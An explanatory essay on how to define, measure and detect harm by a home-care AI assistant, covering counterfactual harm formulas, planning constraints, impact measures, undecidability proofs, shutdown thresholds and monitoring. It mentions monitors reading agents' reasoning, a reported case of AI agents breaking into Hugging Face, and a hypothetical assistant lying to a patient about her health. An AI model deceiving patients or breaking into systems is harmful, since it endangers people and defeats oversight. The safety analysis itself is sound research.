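The same distinction applies to reminders. If a software update deletes a reminder that was due at eight, the patient gets the reminder in the closest world without the update, so the update harmed her. If nobody ever scheduled a reminder, the closest world is harder to identify, and the assistant has probably just failed to help. Hanna adds that anyone who thinks the golf clubs are too trivial to matter can require a minimum loss, as the margin in the veto rule does.

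The housebound patient is a harder case because nobody ever planned to tell her about the lunch club. On the counterfactual account, the assistant probably didn't harm her by not mentioning it. But the specification requires the assistant to describe the club before treating her silence as a refusal. She therefore has a right to expect the information, and by that baseline the assistant did harm her.

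On the counterfactual account, a treatment can harm a patient who consented to it. Suppose she agrees to a new water tablet, knowing that it will get her up three times a night, and then sleeps badly for a month. If the tablet does nothing else for her, it has harmed her, because she would have been better off without it. Hanna would accept this, because he thinks people confuse harm with wrongdoing. Lethal force in self-defence, for example, harms the attacker even when it is justified. On that view, the patient has no complaint but has still been harmed, so the makers should test for harm first and then apply her waiver. The waiver covers only what she agreed to, which excludes a double dose of the tablet and any harm to the husband she wakes.

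Philosophers haven't settled this debate. *A Simple Analysis of Harm* concludes that the counterfactual account and its causal rivals are probably all false. Some philosophers, including Alastair Norcross, conclude that whether an act harms depends on the context in which people discuss it, while *Some Acts Really Harm* defends the standard account against him. Northcott's *Harm and Causation* analyses harm as being caused to be worse off relative to a contrast. A designer doesn't have to settle the debate but does have to specify the contrast in the rule, because a detector has no conversation to infer it from.

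### Two formal definitions

In *Counterfactual harm*, Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022) quantify harm using the counterfactual account. Their leading example is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the other 40%, half of whom survive anyway. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20% through an allergic reaction. Either way, 80% of patients survive, but only treatment 2 kills patients who would have lived without it.

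Their definition of harm, written here for a finite number of outcomes, is:

h(a, x, y; M) = Σ P(Y_ā = y* | a, x, y; M) × max{0, U(ā, x, y*) − U(a, x, y)}

The sum runs over every outcome y* that could have come about instead. The symbols mean:

- a is the action the system took, and ā is the default action, which serves as the baseline.
- x is the context, such as the patient's medical history, which the action cannot change.
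- y is the actual outcome.
- M is a causal model, a set of equations for how actions, context and chance produce outcomes.
- P(Y_ā = y* | a, x, y; M) is the probability, given everything that did happen, that the default action would have led to y*.
- U is the person's utility, a number for how good the result is for them.
- max{0, …} keeps only the cases in which the person would have been better off under the default.

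If survival counts as 1, death as 0, and no treatment is the default, the expected harm is the probability that a patient dies under treatment but would have lived without it. This is 0 for treatment 1 and 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 for treatment 2, because in the model half of the allergic patients would have recovered untreated. The expected benefit is the probability that a patient lives under treatment but would have died without it, which is 0.3 for treatment 1 and 0.4 for treatment 2. Benefit minus harm is 0.3 for both, so an expected-utility maximiser has no reason to prefer the safer treatment. Richens and colleagues therefore subtract λ × h from the utility, where h is the harm and λ sets how strongly the system avoids it. In a model of the antipsychotic drug aripiprazole, they found a dose that cut expected harm by 90% and lost only 2% of the treatment's effect.

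They also prove that, under mild conditions, any objective based only on outcomes will favour needlessly harmful actions after some change in the environment. One of their examples is an AI assistant that manages a woman's healthcare and seems safe when first deployed. The theorem doesn't show that such a change is likely, but it is still a problem for a detector that counts only deaths and admissions, which could not tell the two treatments apart.

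The drawback of this definition is that it requires a causal model. Nobody can both give a treatment to a patient and withhold it from the same patient, so survival rates alone can't be used to work out how many allergic patients would have lived without it. Treatment 2's harm would be 0 if the disease would have killed all of them, and 0.2 if they would all have recovered untreated, but the survival rates would be the same in both cases.

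Beckers and colleagues give a yes-or-no definition instead. Let o be the actual outcome, u(o) its utility, and d a default utility, the level below which the person counts as badly off. An action x harms someone if it meets two conditions:

- H1: u(o) < d.
- H2: there is an alternative action x′ and a better outcome o′ such that doing x rather than x′ caused o rather than o′.

"Caused" has a technical meaning here. The test is whether replacing x with x′, while holding some other facts as they actually were, changes the outcome. The cannonball did not kill Batman because he was already dead from the heart attack. If the heart attack is removed but that fact about the cannonball is held fixed, he lives, so the heart attack caused his death and harmed him.

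Strict harm requires a third condition, H3, that x′ would not in fact have led to an outcome worse than o. Beckers and colleagues apply it to a self-driving car that steers into a safety fence, injuring its driver, Bob, to avoid hitting a stationary car, which would have injured him more severely. Compared with doing nothing, the car harmed Bob but did not strictly harm him. Bob insists that he could have avoided both collisions if the car had alerted him, and if alerting him counts as an option, he suffered strict harm. The definition doesn't settle who is right, but it shows that the dispute is about which options to count.

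### One wrong dose, worked both ways

Suppose a doctor has cut a patient's heart medicine from 10 mg to 2.5 mg. An AI assistant, working from the old record, orders 10 mg, and the patient faints and breaks a hip. The pharmacy's software automatically sends 10 mg unless it gets an order, so the patient would have received the same dose without the assistant. Let the patient's utility be 0.9 on the right dose, 0.5 with no tablets and 0.3 with a broken hip. All these figures are invented.

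Richens and colleagues' formula gives three different answers, depending on the comparison:

| Comparison | What would have happened | Harm |
|---|---|---|
| No order | The pharmacy sends 10 mg and the hip breaks (0.3) | 0 |
| No order, with the pharmacy's software held silent | The patient has no tablets (0.5) | 0.2 |
| The correct order | The patient stays well (0.9) | 0.6 |

The middle row uses their path-specific version, which leaves out any effect the assistant's action has through the pharmacy. The probability term matters when the cause is uncertain. If there is a 20% chance that he would have fallen even on the right dose, the harm in the last row drops to 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48.

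For Beckers and colleagues, the natural default utility is 0.9, since the patient has a right to expect the prescribed dose. His actual utility of 0.3 is lower, so H1 holds. To test H2, we replace the wrong order with no order and keep the pharmacy's software silent, as it actually was. He then has no tablets and a utility of 0.5, which is higher than 0.3, so H2 also holds and the assistant harmed him. If the makers had set the default at 0.3, on the grounds that the pharmacy would have made the same mistake, H1 would have failed and the assistant would not have counted as harming him.

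Each group has criticised the other's definition. Beckers and colleagues object that Richens and colleagues don't explain how to choose which paths to leave out, so a modeller can tailor the result. They also object that, if standard care is the default action, the definition implies that a doctor who follows the guidelines and triggers a rare allergy has done no harm. Richens and colleagues reply that the default is only a point of comparison, and that anyone interested in the harm done by the drug itself should compare the drug with no treatment.

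Their main counter-objection is that an action can cause a bad outcome without harming anyone. Suppose an officer decides not to rescue a drowning soldier, and an enemy sharpshooter kills the soldier. If the officer had tried, a second sharpshooter would have killed the soldier instead. If we hold fixed the fact that the second sharpshooter didn't fire, the officer's decision counts as causing the death and therefore as harming the soldier, even though the soldier would have died either way.

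They also point out that comparing outcomes with a default utility can miss harm that someone else repairs. Suppose the assistant charges a patient twice for a refill and his daughter gives him the money back. He is no poorer than he expected to be, so H1 is not met. The path-specific formula still counts the loss, because he would have been better off with a correct charge and the same gift. Neither definition counts a wrong dose that a carer spots in time, except for the afternoon the carer loses.

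For the home-care rule, comparison with correct service seems the best of these options. The makers could add a line to the specification:

> The assistant causes an outcome if the outcome would not have happened had the assistant followed the prescription, the care plan and this rule.

This criterion includes the deleted reminder and, despite the pharmacy's software, the wrong dose. It excludes disease progression and the unforeseeable allergy. It fails if the assistant and the pharmacy both send 10 mg on the same morning, because correcting only one order would still leave the patient with the wrong tablets. To cover that case, the makers need a condition that applies to the order itself, regardless of its consequences.

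### Rules for planning software

Weld and Etzioni's *The First Law of Robotics* (1994) was an early attempt to give software rules of this kind. The title comes from Isaac Asimov's fictional First Law, which forbids robots to injure people or to let them come to harm "through inaction". In one of the paper's examples, a user tells a program to free up disk space, and it does so by deleting irreplaceable files.

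"The First Law of Robotics (a call to arms)" defines two constraints for software that plans a sequence of actions before acting. A plan satisfies *dont-disturb(C)* if no action in it makes the condition C false anywhere that C was true at the start. A plan satisfies *restore(C)* if C is true again by the end wherever it was true at the start, unless the user's goal requires otherwise. The program must obey *dont-disturb* even against the user's orders, so it must refuse to delete the only copy of a file. It may violate *restore* if the user's command can't be carried out any other way, for example by leaving a file uncompressed.

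When a proposed action threatens a *dont-disturb* constraint, the planner checks whether the threat is real. If it is, the planner can look for conditions under which the action would do no damage, add a step that removes the danger, such as copying the file to tape first, or drop the action and search for another. The home-care makers could write a constraint in the same style:

dont-disturb(¬sent(o) ∨ matches_prescription(o) ∨ confirmed(o))

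In words, every order o must be unsent, match the prescription, or have a pharmacist's confirmation. This condition catches the 10 mg order no matter how many other systems would have made the same mistake. In Weld and Etzioni's design, a violation blocks the plan, whereas under a self-termination rule it would shut down the assistant.

Weld and Etzioni use the earlier-state baseline, which is the state of the world when the user gives the command. It avoids attributing other people's changes to the software only because they assumed that the software is the sole cause of change. They also assumed that the software has complete information and that its actions have predictable effects. These assumptions suit a file system much better than a house with a sick person in it, as the paper's list of open problems suggests.

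Weld and Etzioni left the problem of harm "through inaction" largely unsolved. They expected users to be extremely annoyed by software that stops them from harming themselves. Such software might also refuse useful work and spend all its time looking for dangers to prevent. A home-care assistant with that duty would have reason to watch its patients around the clock. Limiting the duty to reminders and checks in the care plan avoids this, but the assistant would then ignore any danger that the plan's author didn't foresee.

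### Measuring impact instead of harm

Later researchers tried to avoid listing each protected condition. They used impact measures, which penalise an AI system for changing the world more than its task requires and do not need a theory of which changes are bad for people.

Victoria Krakovna and colleagues at DeepMind proposed relative reachability in 2018. This measure penalises a system for making possible states of the world harder to reach than they would have been from a baseline state. The penalty is the average loss of reachability across all states. Breaking a vase is penalised because the system can no longer reach any state in which the vase is intact.

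The choice of baseline also causes problems here. If the baseline is the starting state, the system has an incentive to prevent changes made by others, such as by stopping a diner from eating his sushi. If the baseline is a world in which the system never acted, it has an incentive to undo the benefits of its own actions. A robot rewarded for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt may collect the reward and then put the vase back, because the vase would have broken without the robot. Krakovna and colleagues therefore compared each action with doing nothing at that moment.

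Alexander Turner, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Prasad Tadepalli used the same comparison in attainable utility preservation. Leaving aside a scaling factor, their penalty is:

Penalty(s, a) = Σ |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, ∅)|

Here s is the current situation, a is the proposed action and ∅ is doing nothing. Q_i is how well the system could go on to achieve auxiliary goal i, a side goal used only for measurement. The sum runs over all the auxiliary goals. The system maximises its ordinary reward minus λ times the penalty. Because of the absolute value bars, the penalty counts gains in ability as well as losses, which discourages the system from acquiring power it doesn't need. In small simulated worlds, even randomly generated auxiliary goals helped to prevent side effects.

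A shutdown rule could shut the system down when the penalty passes a limit. Suppose one auxiliary goal is to keep a patient supplied with tablets for the month, and a mistaken order uses up his allowance, so that Q falls from 0.9 to 0.4. The order adds 0.5 to the penalty without anyone having to define wellbeing. But doing nothing always has a penalty of zero, so the measure counts failing to send a reminder as no impact, however much the patient relies on it.

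Harm done by words is the larger gap for a system that mostly talks. When the assistant falsely tells the woman with heart failure that she is getting better, it can still order her tablets, ring her daughter and book her nurse as easily as before, so the penalty is zero. The designers could add her beliefs to the states that a reachability measure tracks. But an honest answer would also change her beliefs, perhaps more drastically and less reversibly, so the measure could penalise it more heavily than the lie.

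## Deciding how likely harm must be before the system stops

Most of the conditions written so far apply only after harm has occurred. For example, the assistant has to shut down if it causes a hospital admission or a false belief about a diagnosis. The naive rule applied earlier, because it required a shutdown whenever the assistant "could" interfere with someone's wellbeing.

In a rule that shuts a system down when it "could" harm people, "could" might mean that harm is merely possible, that the system can establish in advance that it will do harm, or that harm is likely enough to justify stopping. A well-known impossibility proof limits what any checker can establish in advance. A workable rule needs a probability threshold.

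### If harm is merely possible

*Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016) points out that nobody can prove that opening a phone app won't start a chain of events that ends with missile launch codes being sent, and that people use their phones every day anyway.

If any possibility of harm is enough to require a shutdown, the phone should switch itself off, just as the naive rule would stop the assistant at its first reminder. This condition also fails to separate low-risk actions from high-risk ones. An order for the right dose could harm a patient with an unknown allergy, and an order for ten times the right dose could harm a patient too.

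If "could harm" means that harm is possible at all, more evidence of safety doesn't help. When a patient has taken the same tablet for ten years without trouble, a bad reaction tomorrow is very unlikely but still possible, and that will still be true after another ten years. On this reading, the assistant may run only if someone can prove that it will do no harm, which raises the question of whether a program could supply such proofs.

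### A checker for every program

Alfonseca and colleagues base their answer on the halting problem, the problem of determining whether a given program, run on a given input, will eventually stop or run forever. Waiting doesn't settle the question. They mention a machine with only five internal states that runs for 47,176,870 steps before it stops. Someone who gave up after 40 million steps might have concluded that it never would.

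In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can correctly determine, in every case, whether a given program will eventually stop on a given input. If such a program, called Halt, existed, anyone could use it to write another program, G. G would take a program's code and use Halt to check whether that program stops when it receives its own code as input. G would run forever if the answer was yes and stop if it was no. When given its own code, G would therefore do the opposite of what Halt predicted. Halt would be wrong about G, so a program that is right in every case can't exist.

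Alfonseca and colleagues use this result to show that a perfect harm checker can't exist either:

1. Suppose a program Harm(R, D) always finishes, and returns TRUE if running program R on input D harms people and FALSE if it doesn't.
2. Take any program T and any input I. Write a program HaltHarm(T, I) that first runs T on I, in isolation so that this step hurts nobody, and then carries out a harmful action.
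3. HaltHarm reaches the harmful action only if T stops, so it harms people if and only if T stops on I.
4. Harm(HaltHarm, (T, I)) would therefore reveal whether T stops, for every T and I. Turing proved that no program can do this, so no program can do what Harm is supposed to do.

In technical terms, the harm problem is undecidable, meaning that no program always finishes and always gives the right answer.

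*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) gives an example, adapted here to home care. A program goes through the even numbers from 4 upwards, looking for one that is not the sum of two primes, and orders a tenfold dose of heart medicine if it finds one. The program is harmless if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is true, and mathematicians have neither proved nor refuted it. They have found no counterexample below 4 × 10^18, so the program would pass any test of reasonable length.

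Pérez-Acle also proves that someone who watches a program for long enough will catch any forbidden action it takes, but that no method can clear every program that never takes one. A detector can therefore recognise a wrong order when the assistant sends it, but can't always rule one out in advance.

### What the proof leaves open

The proof rules out a checker that works for every possible program, but the makers want to check only one. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, a Cambridge research institute, made this point in its *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021). It observes that Pythagoras' theorem has a proof even though no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement. Although Yampolskiy (2020) argues in *On Controllability of AI* that people cannot fully control advanced AI, even he accepts that engineers can verify a fixed program for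 playing noughts and crosses from its source code.

Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated this objection. They assume that a superintelligent machine must be able to simulate any program, so checking the machine would mean checking every program. They accept that formal verification, which proves mathematically that a program meets its specification, works for restricted programs such as those that schedule trains. But they think the same restrictions would rule out a system meant to help with epidemics or poverty. CSER replies that engineers could build even a very capable system so that it doesn't run arbitrary programs, because the problems people want solved are not arbitrary. It adds that the consequences of a complex program may still be very hard to predict in practice.

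CSER's reply is enough for the home-care assistant, whoever is right about superintelligence. The assistant needs to look up records, place orders and send messages, none of which requires running whatever code it receives, but its makers have to keep it from gaining that ability. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (Franco and Gershenson, 2026) shows that a list of approved tools offers no guarantee if the tools are powerful enough. An agent with an interpreter, software that executes any code it is given, can run a dangerous program by passing it to the interpreter as data. A developer who adds a code tool so the assistant can chart blood pressure may bring the problem back.

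Franco and Gershenson suggest that a chatbot could use a person in the same way, by passing on a harmful instruction that he then carries out. The analogy is loose, since people don't follow every instruction they receive, but it highlights the proof's assumption that the program contains a known harmful operation. The assistant mostly sends words. Whether "take two tablets now" harms a patient depends on whether she has already taken two, and nobody can find that out by reading the assistant's code.

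Another way around the proof is to have the checker reject any program it cannot prove safe, even if some of those are safe. According to *Intent-Driven Computing* (2026), which discusses software agents in business, no analysis of arbitrary programs can be sound, complete and decidable at once. A safety checker that always finishes and never passes an unsafe program must therefore reject some safe ones.

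Pérez-Acle shows how to construct a safe program that a given sound checker will never approve. The program searches for proof that the checker has approved it, and does something forbidden only if it finds that proof. A sound checker cannot approve it, so the program never does anything forbidden. Nobody would write such a program by accident, and Pérez-Acle's simulations on 2.2 million random programs suggest that this problem arises with adversarial programs rather than typical ones.

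Caution has more mundane drawbacks for the assistant. Suppose the checker can clear reminders copied from the care plan and orders that match the prescription, but not the 3% (an invented figure) of exchanges in which patients chat. That leaves 30,000 uncleared exchanges a day. If each one triggered a shutdown, the assistant would run for about three seconds on average before stopping. If nurses instead reviewed each exchange before the reply was sent, at two minutes each, the work would take 1,000 hours a day, or 125 nurses on eight-hour shifts.

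A cautious checker is therefore much better suited to blocking single orders than to shutting down the whole service. Pérez-Acle notes that a gatekeeper needs only a checkable list that contains everything it must let through and nothing it must refuse, even if it can't classify every program correctly. Prescriptions provide such a list for orders, but nobody has one for conversation.

### Machines that always halt

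Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, accept the impossibility proof but argue that the right architecture avoids it. They propose building AI systems that are guaranteed to finish every computation in a limited number of steps, as an ordinary neural network does. "Halt" here means finishing a calculation, not shutting down because someone is at risk.

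Suppose such a system takes inputs of L bits, and a judge program returns TRUE if an output is acceptable for its input. A checker could run the system on all 2^L possible inputs, apply the judge to each output, and reach a correct verdict in finite time. The problem is then decidable, but Melo and colleagues concede that it may still be intractable. At 8 bits per character, a 100-character message has 800 bits, so the checker would have to try 2^800 inputs, a number with 241 digits.

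Melo and colleagues also propose a less demanding method, which is to run the judge on each output as it appears and replace any unacceptable one with a harmless stock reply. This works for any system that always finishes, but only if someone has already written the judge. Melo and colleagues assume someone has, though they say defining it is the main practical difficulty. The assistant's judge would have to contain the whole definition of interference, and it would still have no information on whether the patient had already taken her tablets unless someone had told the assistant.

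Agents cause a further problem. An agent runs a language model repeatedly, feeding each result into the next step, so it may never stop even if every step finishes. Melo and colleagues suggest a counter that forces the agent into a final state after a fixed number of steps.

Franco and Gershenson's results show that the makers would have to limit the running time of the model's tools as well as count the model's own steps. They describe an agent that asks an outside tool to run some program and, if the tool returns an answer, makes a dangerous request and stops. The agent takes only a few steps, but no algorithm can decide for every input whether it is safe, because that depends on whether the tool ever returns an answer.

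Franco and Gershenson prove that safety becomes decidable if there are limits on running time, the context the agent reads and the size of stored values, provided that a program can recognise a dangerous request. The problem is still PSPACE-complete, meaning it is among the hardest that a computer can solve with a moderate (polynomial) amount of memory. No known method solves all large problems of this kind in a reasonable time. Pérez-Acle proves that if programs may run for T steps, a checker that is always right must take essentially all T steps on some of them. In the worst case, checking a program in advance is therefore no quicker than running it in a sealed test environment.

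Melo and colleagues resolve the undecidability, but exhaustive checking is still impractical for most systems. They also acknowledge that halting doesn't guarantee alignment. For example, an assistant could finish every computation on time and still send a million wrong messages a day.

Time limits are still worth having because they make some duties checkable. Pérez-Acle proves that no method can confirm every case in which a program will eventually answer everyone, or every case in which it won't. But if the rule requires every evening reminder to go out by 8:15 p.m., anyone can check at that time whether they all did.

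### Deriving a threshold

When Alfonseca and colleagues published their proof in a journal in 2021, they added that approximate solutions might still be useful. They wrote that, at best, people would have to accept an "arbitrarily small, yet positive, error rate" in deciding whether a machine is harmful. If some error is unavoidable, the system's makers need to decide how large a risk of harm justifies a shutdown.

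Consider the choice between running the assistant for the next day and shutting it down for the day. Let:

- p be the probability that the assistant will cause a certain harm if it keeps running;
- H be the size of that harm;
- q be the chance that shutting down would avert the harm, if it was otherwise going to happen;
- C be the harm done by shutting down, for example through missed doses.

If the assistant keeps running, the expected harm is pH. If it shuts down, the harm still happens with probability p(1 − q), and the shutdown adds C, so the expected harm is p(1 − q)H + C. Shutting down is better when

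pH > p(1 − q)H + C

Subtracting p(1 − q)H from both sides leaves pqH > C. The assistant should therefore shut down when p is above the threshold

p* = C / (qH)

In an invented example, H is 1,000 points of life satisfaction lost for a year, as when 200 patients lose 5 points each, q is 0.8, and C is 10 points. Then p* = 10 / (0.8 × 1,000) = 0.0125, or 1.25%. At a risk of 2%, the expected harm is 20 points if the assistant keeps running and 4 + 10 = 14 points if it shuts down, so it should stop. At a risk of 1%, the expected harm is 10 points if it keeps running and 2 + 10 = 12 points if it shuts down, so it should keep going.

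The threshold changes a great deal with the circumstances:

| Situation | H | q | C | p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting example | 1,000 | 0.8 | 10 | 1.25% |
| Shutdown usually comes too late | 1,000 | 0.1 | 10 | 10% |
| Many patients are about to need a reminder | 1,000 | 0.8 | 50 | 6.25% |
| Few patients need anything that day | 1,000 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.125% |
| Only one patient is at risk | 5 | 0.8 | 10 | 250% |

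A threshold above 100% means the assistant should never shut down for that harm, even if the harm is certain. In the last row, stopping would save 4 points on average but lose 10.

That result conflicts with the veto in the specification, under which a grave loss to one person is enough for a shutdown, because the formula adds up everyone's losses, as the sum rule does. The makers can't just apply the veto to risks. A veto on any chance of a grave loss would make bare possibility the standard again, and a shutdown may also cause one patient a grave loss. They could instead give grave individual losses extra weight. If the one patient's loss counted as 100 points rather than 5, the threshold would be 12.5%. The veto could still apply to harm that has already happened.

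### Risk per exchange and risk per day

Suppose that each exchange has an independent one-in-a-million chance of causing the 1,000-point harm. This is far below 1.25%, so a detector that compared each exchange with the threshold would never trip. But over 1,000,000 exchanges, the chance of at least one such harm is

1 − (1 − 0.000001)^1,000,000 ≈ 0.63

or 63% a day.

The detector wrongly compares the risk of a single exchange with a threshold for a whole day. Spreading the 10 points of harm from a day's shutdown evenly over a million exchanges makes C 0.00001 points per exchange. The threshold is then 0.00001 / (0.8 × 1,000), or one in 80 million, so a one-in-a-million risk is 80 times the threshold.

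The daily figure of 63% is only about 50 times the daily threshold. The difference arises because 63% is the chance of at least one harm, so a day with three harms counts the same as a day with one. Where harms can repeat, the makers should replace p with the expected number of harms, here 1 a day. That is 80 times the daily threshold of 0.0125, so the daily and per-exchange calculations agree.

A risk that stays just below the daily threshold also adds up. At 1.25% a day, the chance of at least one such harm in a year is about 99%. The specification therefore has to name a period:

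> The assistant must shut down for the next day if doing so would avert more expected harm than it would cause.

The calculation so far assumes that mishaps are independent, but a faulty update can repeat one mistake in thousands of homes. Suppose a faulty update causes 1,000 mishaps on one day in every 1,000, and there are no mishaps on the other days. The average harm is still one mishap a day, but the chance of any mishap on a given day falls from 63% to 0.1%. If a detector finds the fault after 20 mishaps, a shutdown prevents the other 980.

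A self-termination rule is more useful against risks that rise suddenly than against a constant background risk. Shutting the assistant down for a day does much less to reduce harm from a constant risk, because the risk is just as high when the assistant comes back. If the background risk is too high, the makers shouldn't have put the assistant into service.

### Who sets the numbers

The company that runs the assistant loses money when the assistant shuts down, so it has a reason to estimate H low and C high. If it halves H to 500 and quadruples C to 40, the threshold rises from 1.25% to 10%. Each change might look defensible on its own, since nobody can measure H or C precisely.

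Patients won't agree on the numbers either. Franco and Gershenson call danger partly subjective, and imagine that Alice considers a program safe if it damages Bob but spares her. In home care, a woman whose husband can hand her the pills loses little from a shutdown, but a man who lives alone may miss his evening dose, so she might reasonably want a low threshold and he a high one. A panel that included patients, carers and a regulator could set H and C, and the makers could supply evidence about p and q. The assistant should not set any of these four values without outside checks, because it could then choose its own threshold.

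The public may also judge a machine's mistakes more harshly than a nurse's. Yampolskiy expects that society is unlikely to tolerate a machine's mistakes even if it makes fewer than people do. A panel that shared this attitude might count a harm as twice as bad because a machine caused it, which would halve the threshold. The assistant would then cause fewer mishaps but shut down more often, and more patients could miss their medicines as a result.

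### Tiny chances of vast harm

When H is enormous, the formula can require a shutdown even if harm is extremely unlikely. Suppose the missile story would lower the wellbeing of each of 8 billion people by 5 points, so that H is 40 billion. With q and C as before, the threshold is about one in 3.2 billion. It is hard to see how anyone could show that the true risk is lower. If the makers assign it a slightly higher probability, the assistant must shut down, so the rule again requires a shutdown whenever harm is merely possible. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging.

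One reply is that shutting down carries equally speculative dangers. For example, a missed reminder might somehow lead to a war. If there is no reason to think either danger more likely, the two cancel out. But they must cancel almost exactly, because with 40 billion points at stake, even a tiny difference between the two probabilities outweighs 10 points of ordinary harm.

The makers could also have the system ignore any risk below some floor, such as one in a million. This makes sense for a single decision, but it fails when the system makes the decision a million times a day. If the floor were slightly above one in a million, the system would ignore a one-in-a-million risk in every exchange, and the daily risk would again be 63%. A floor has to apply to the total risk over a period, and to related risks taken together, or the system could ignore a large danger made up of many small risks.

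The assistant's makers would do better to limit H itself. If the assistant can order no more than a month's supply of prescribed tablets for each patient, and can contact only the patients, their relatives and carers, and the pharmacies, the worst harm it can plausibly do is much smaller. The makers can then work with harms for which they have some evidence.

This option may not exist for more capable systems. Yampolskiy focuses on the worst case, a superintelligence that repeatedly improves itself, and argues that when humanity's survival is at stake there is "no such thing as partial safety". His view implies that no threshold above zero is acceptable. Taken literally, that would forbid any system whose existential risk is above zero, and nobody can prove that even a phone's risk is exactly zero. But his position is stronger when the risk is credible, because people cannot correct a bad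 estimate of p after an extinction. A home-care service can learn from its mistakes, although those mistakes harm patients.

### When the estimate is uncertain

So far the assistant has known p, but in practice it has to work with an estimate. Suppose the assistant suddenly starts to place an unusual number of orders for a higher dose. There is an 80% chance that doctors have changed their prescribing, in which case the risk of the 1,000-point harm is 0.1%. There is a 20% chance that an update has gone wrong, in which case the risk is 10%. (These figures are invented too.)

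The more likely explanation puts the risk at 0.1%, well below the threshold of 1.25%. But the less likely one puts it at 10%, which raises the average risk above the threshold, to 0.8 × 0.1% + 0.2 × 10% = 2.08%. If the assistant must decide at once, it should shut down, because the expected harm is about 14.2 points if it does and 20.8 if it keeps running.

Asking a pharmacist may be better than either continuing to run or shutting down immediately. If the pharmacist could say for certain which explanation was right, the assistant would keep running in the first case, with an expected harm of 1 point, and shut down if the update was faulty, with an expected harm of 30. The average is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 30 = 6.8 points. Checking is therefore better than an immediate shutdown if it adds less than about 7.4 points of expected harm, including any harm that happens while the assistant waits for an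 answer. If the pharmacist takes until Monday to reply, the assistant should probably shut down first.

Very small probabilities are also hard to establish from experience. If each exchange carries an independent risk r, the chance of seeing no mishap in n exchanges is (1 − r)^n, which falls to 5% when n is about 3/r. To be 95% confident that the risk is below one in 80 million, the makers would need about 240 million exchanges without a mishap, or eight months of service. They would also have to notice every mishap, and to start counting again after any update that changed the assistant's behaviour.

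## Detecting harm while the system runs

The makers can count only the mishaps they notice, and the detector has to find them among a million exchanges a day. It can check what the assistant is about to do, what the assistant has written, and what happens to patients afterwards.

Checking planned actions gives the earliest warning. Before an order for 10 mg of heart medicine goes out, software can compare it with the prescription in a fraction of a second. If the assistant writes out its reasoning before it acts, a detector can read that too. According to Axios, OpenAI says its current monitor, which reads its agents' written reasoning, would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI made that claim after the break-in, when it already knew what the monitor had to find.

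Text is available within seconds, but a message can do harm as soon as the patient reads it. A single message may also look harmless. Suppose a patient mentions on Monday that she has stopped cooking, complains on Wednesday that her tablets make her sick on an empty stomach, and asks on Friday whether she can skip a few. A detector that reads one exchange at a time will miss the connection. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes using a model to write short notes on earlier warning signs for use in later conversations. In OpenAI's internal tests across several conversations, safe responses improved by 39% in suicide and self-harm cases and by 52% in cases of harm to others. The notes cover only those dangers, so the makers of the home-care system would need their own version for skipped meals and tablets.

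Even a full transcript rarely shows what a person did next. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude for signs that the chatbot might distort users' beliefs, value judgements or actions. The study mostly measured the potential for distortion, because the researchers could not see what users did after the chat. Severe potential to distort beliefs, the most common severe form, appeared in fewer than one conversation in 1,000. A few users came back and reported actual harm, such as regret at having sent a message Claude had drafted.

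Outcomes are the most direct evidence of harm, but they come last, anywhere from hours to years after the mistake.

### Rare harms and false alarms

Suppose that one exchange in 10,000 is seriously harmful, and that the detector flags 95% of the harmful exchanges and 1% of the harmless ones (all invented figures). On an average day:

| | Exchanges | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 100 | 95 | 5 |
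| Harmless | 999,900 | 9,999 | 989,901 |

The detector raises 10,094 alarms, and 95 of them, or 0.94%, are right. In general, if b is the share of exchanges that are harmful (the base rate), s the share of harmful exchanges that the detector flags, and f the share of harmless ones that it flags, then

P(harmful | alarm) = sb / (sb + f(1 − b))

The result is low because harmless exchanges outnumber harmful ones by 9,999 to 1, so 1% of the harmless ones is still about 100 for every harmful one. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) makes the same point about a disease that affects one person in 10,000. Even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

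A rule that shut the assistant down on any alarm would trigger about every nine seconds. To limit false shutdowns to one a year, the makers would need a false-alarm rate of 1 / (999,900 × 365), or about 2.7 in a billion, which is 3.6 million times lower than 1%.

This rule would be impractical even with a perfect detector, because 100 harmful exchanges a day would trigger a shutdown about every 14 minutes.

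The base rate in the example is realistic for some kinds of trouble. In October 2025 OpenAI published these estimates for ChatGPT:

| Possible signs of | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal thoughts or plans | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

If the home-care patients resembled ChatGPT's users, about 300 of the 200,000 would show signs of suicidal planning or intent in a given week, though most of this distress would presumably be unrelated to the chatbot. Rates this low are also hard to measure, because a classifier that wrongly flagged 0.01% of ordinary messages would produce a rate of 0.01% even if nobody was unwell. OpenAI warns that its estimates may change significantly as its methods improve.

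### Measures from industrial safety

Chemical plants have long had automatic systems that shut a valve when, for example, the pressure gets too high. Engineers measure two kinds of error in these systems. The probability of failure on demand is the chance of a missed trip, in which the system does nothing when it should act. The spurious trip rate is how often the system makes a false trip, acting when nothing is wrong.

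The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) sets standards for these systems. IEC 61508 covers electronic safety systems in general, and IEC 61511 covers the process industries. IEC 61511 (IEC, 2003) defines four safety integrity levels. Level 1 allows an average probability of failure on demand of 1% to 10%, and each higher level lowers this range by a factor of ten.

The detector misses 5% of harmful exchanges, which would put it at level 1 on the scale meant for systems that rarely have to act. For systems in constant demand, like this one, engineers instead count dangerous failures per hour, as Ye (2020) explains in *Deriving Spurious Trip Rate Formulae*. On IEC's scale for continuous operation, level 1 allows fewer than one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours. The detector has one about every five hours, roughly 20,000 times that limit.

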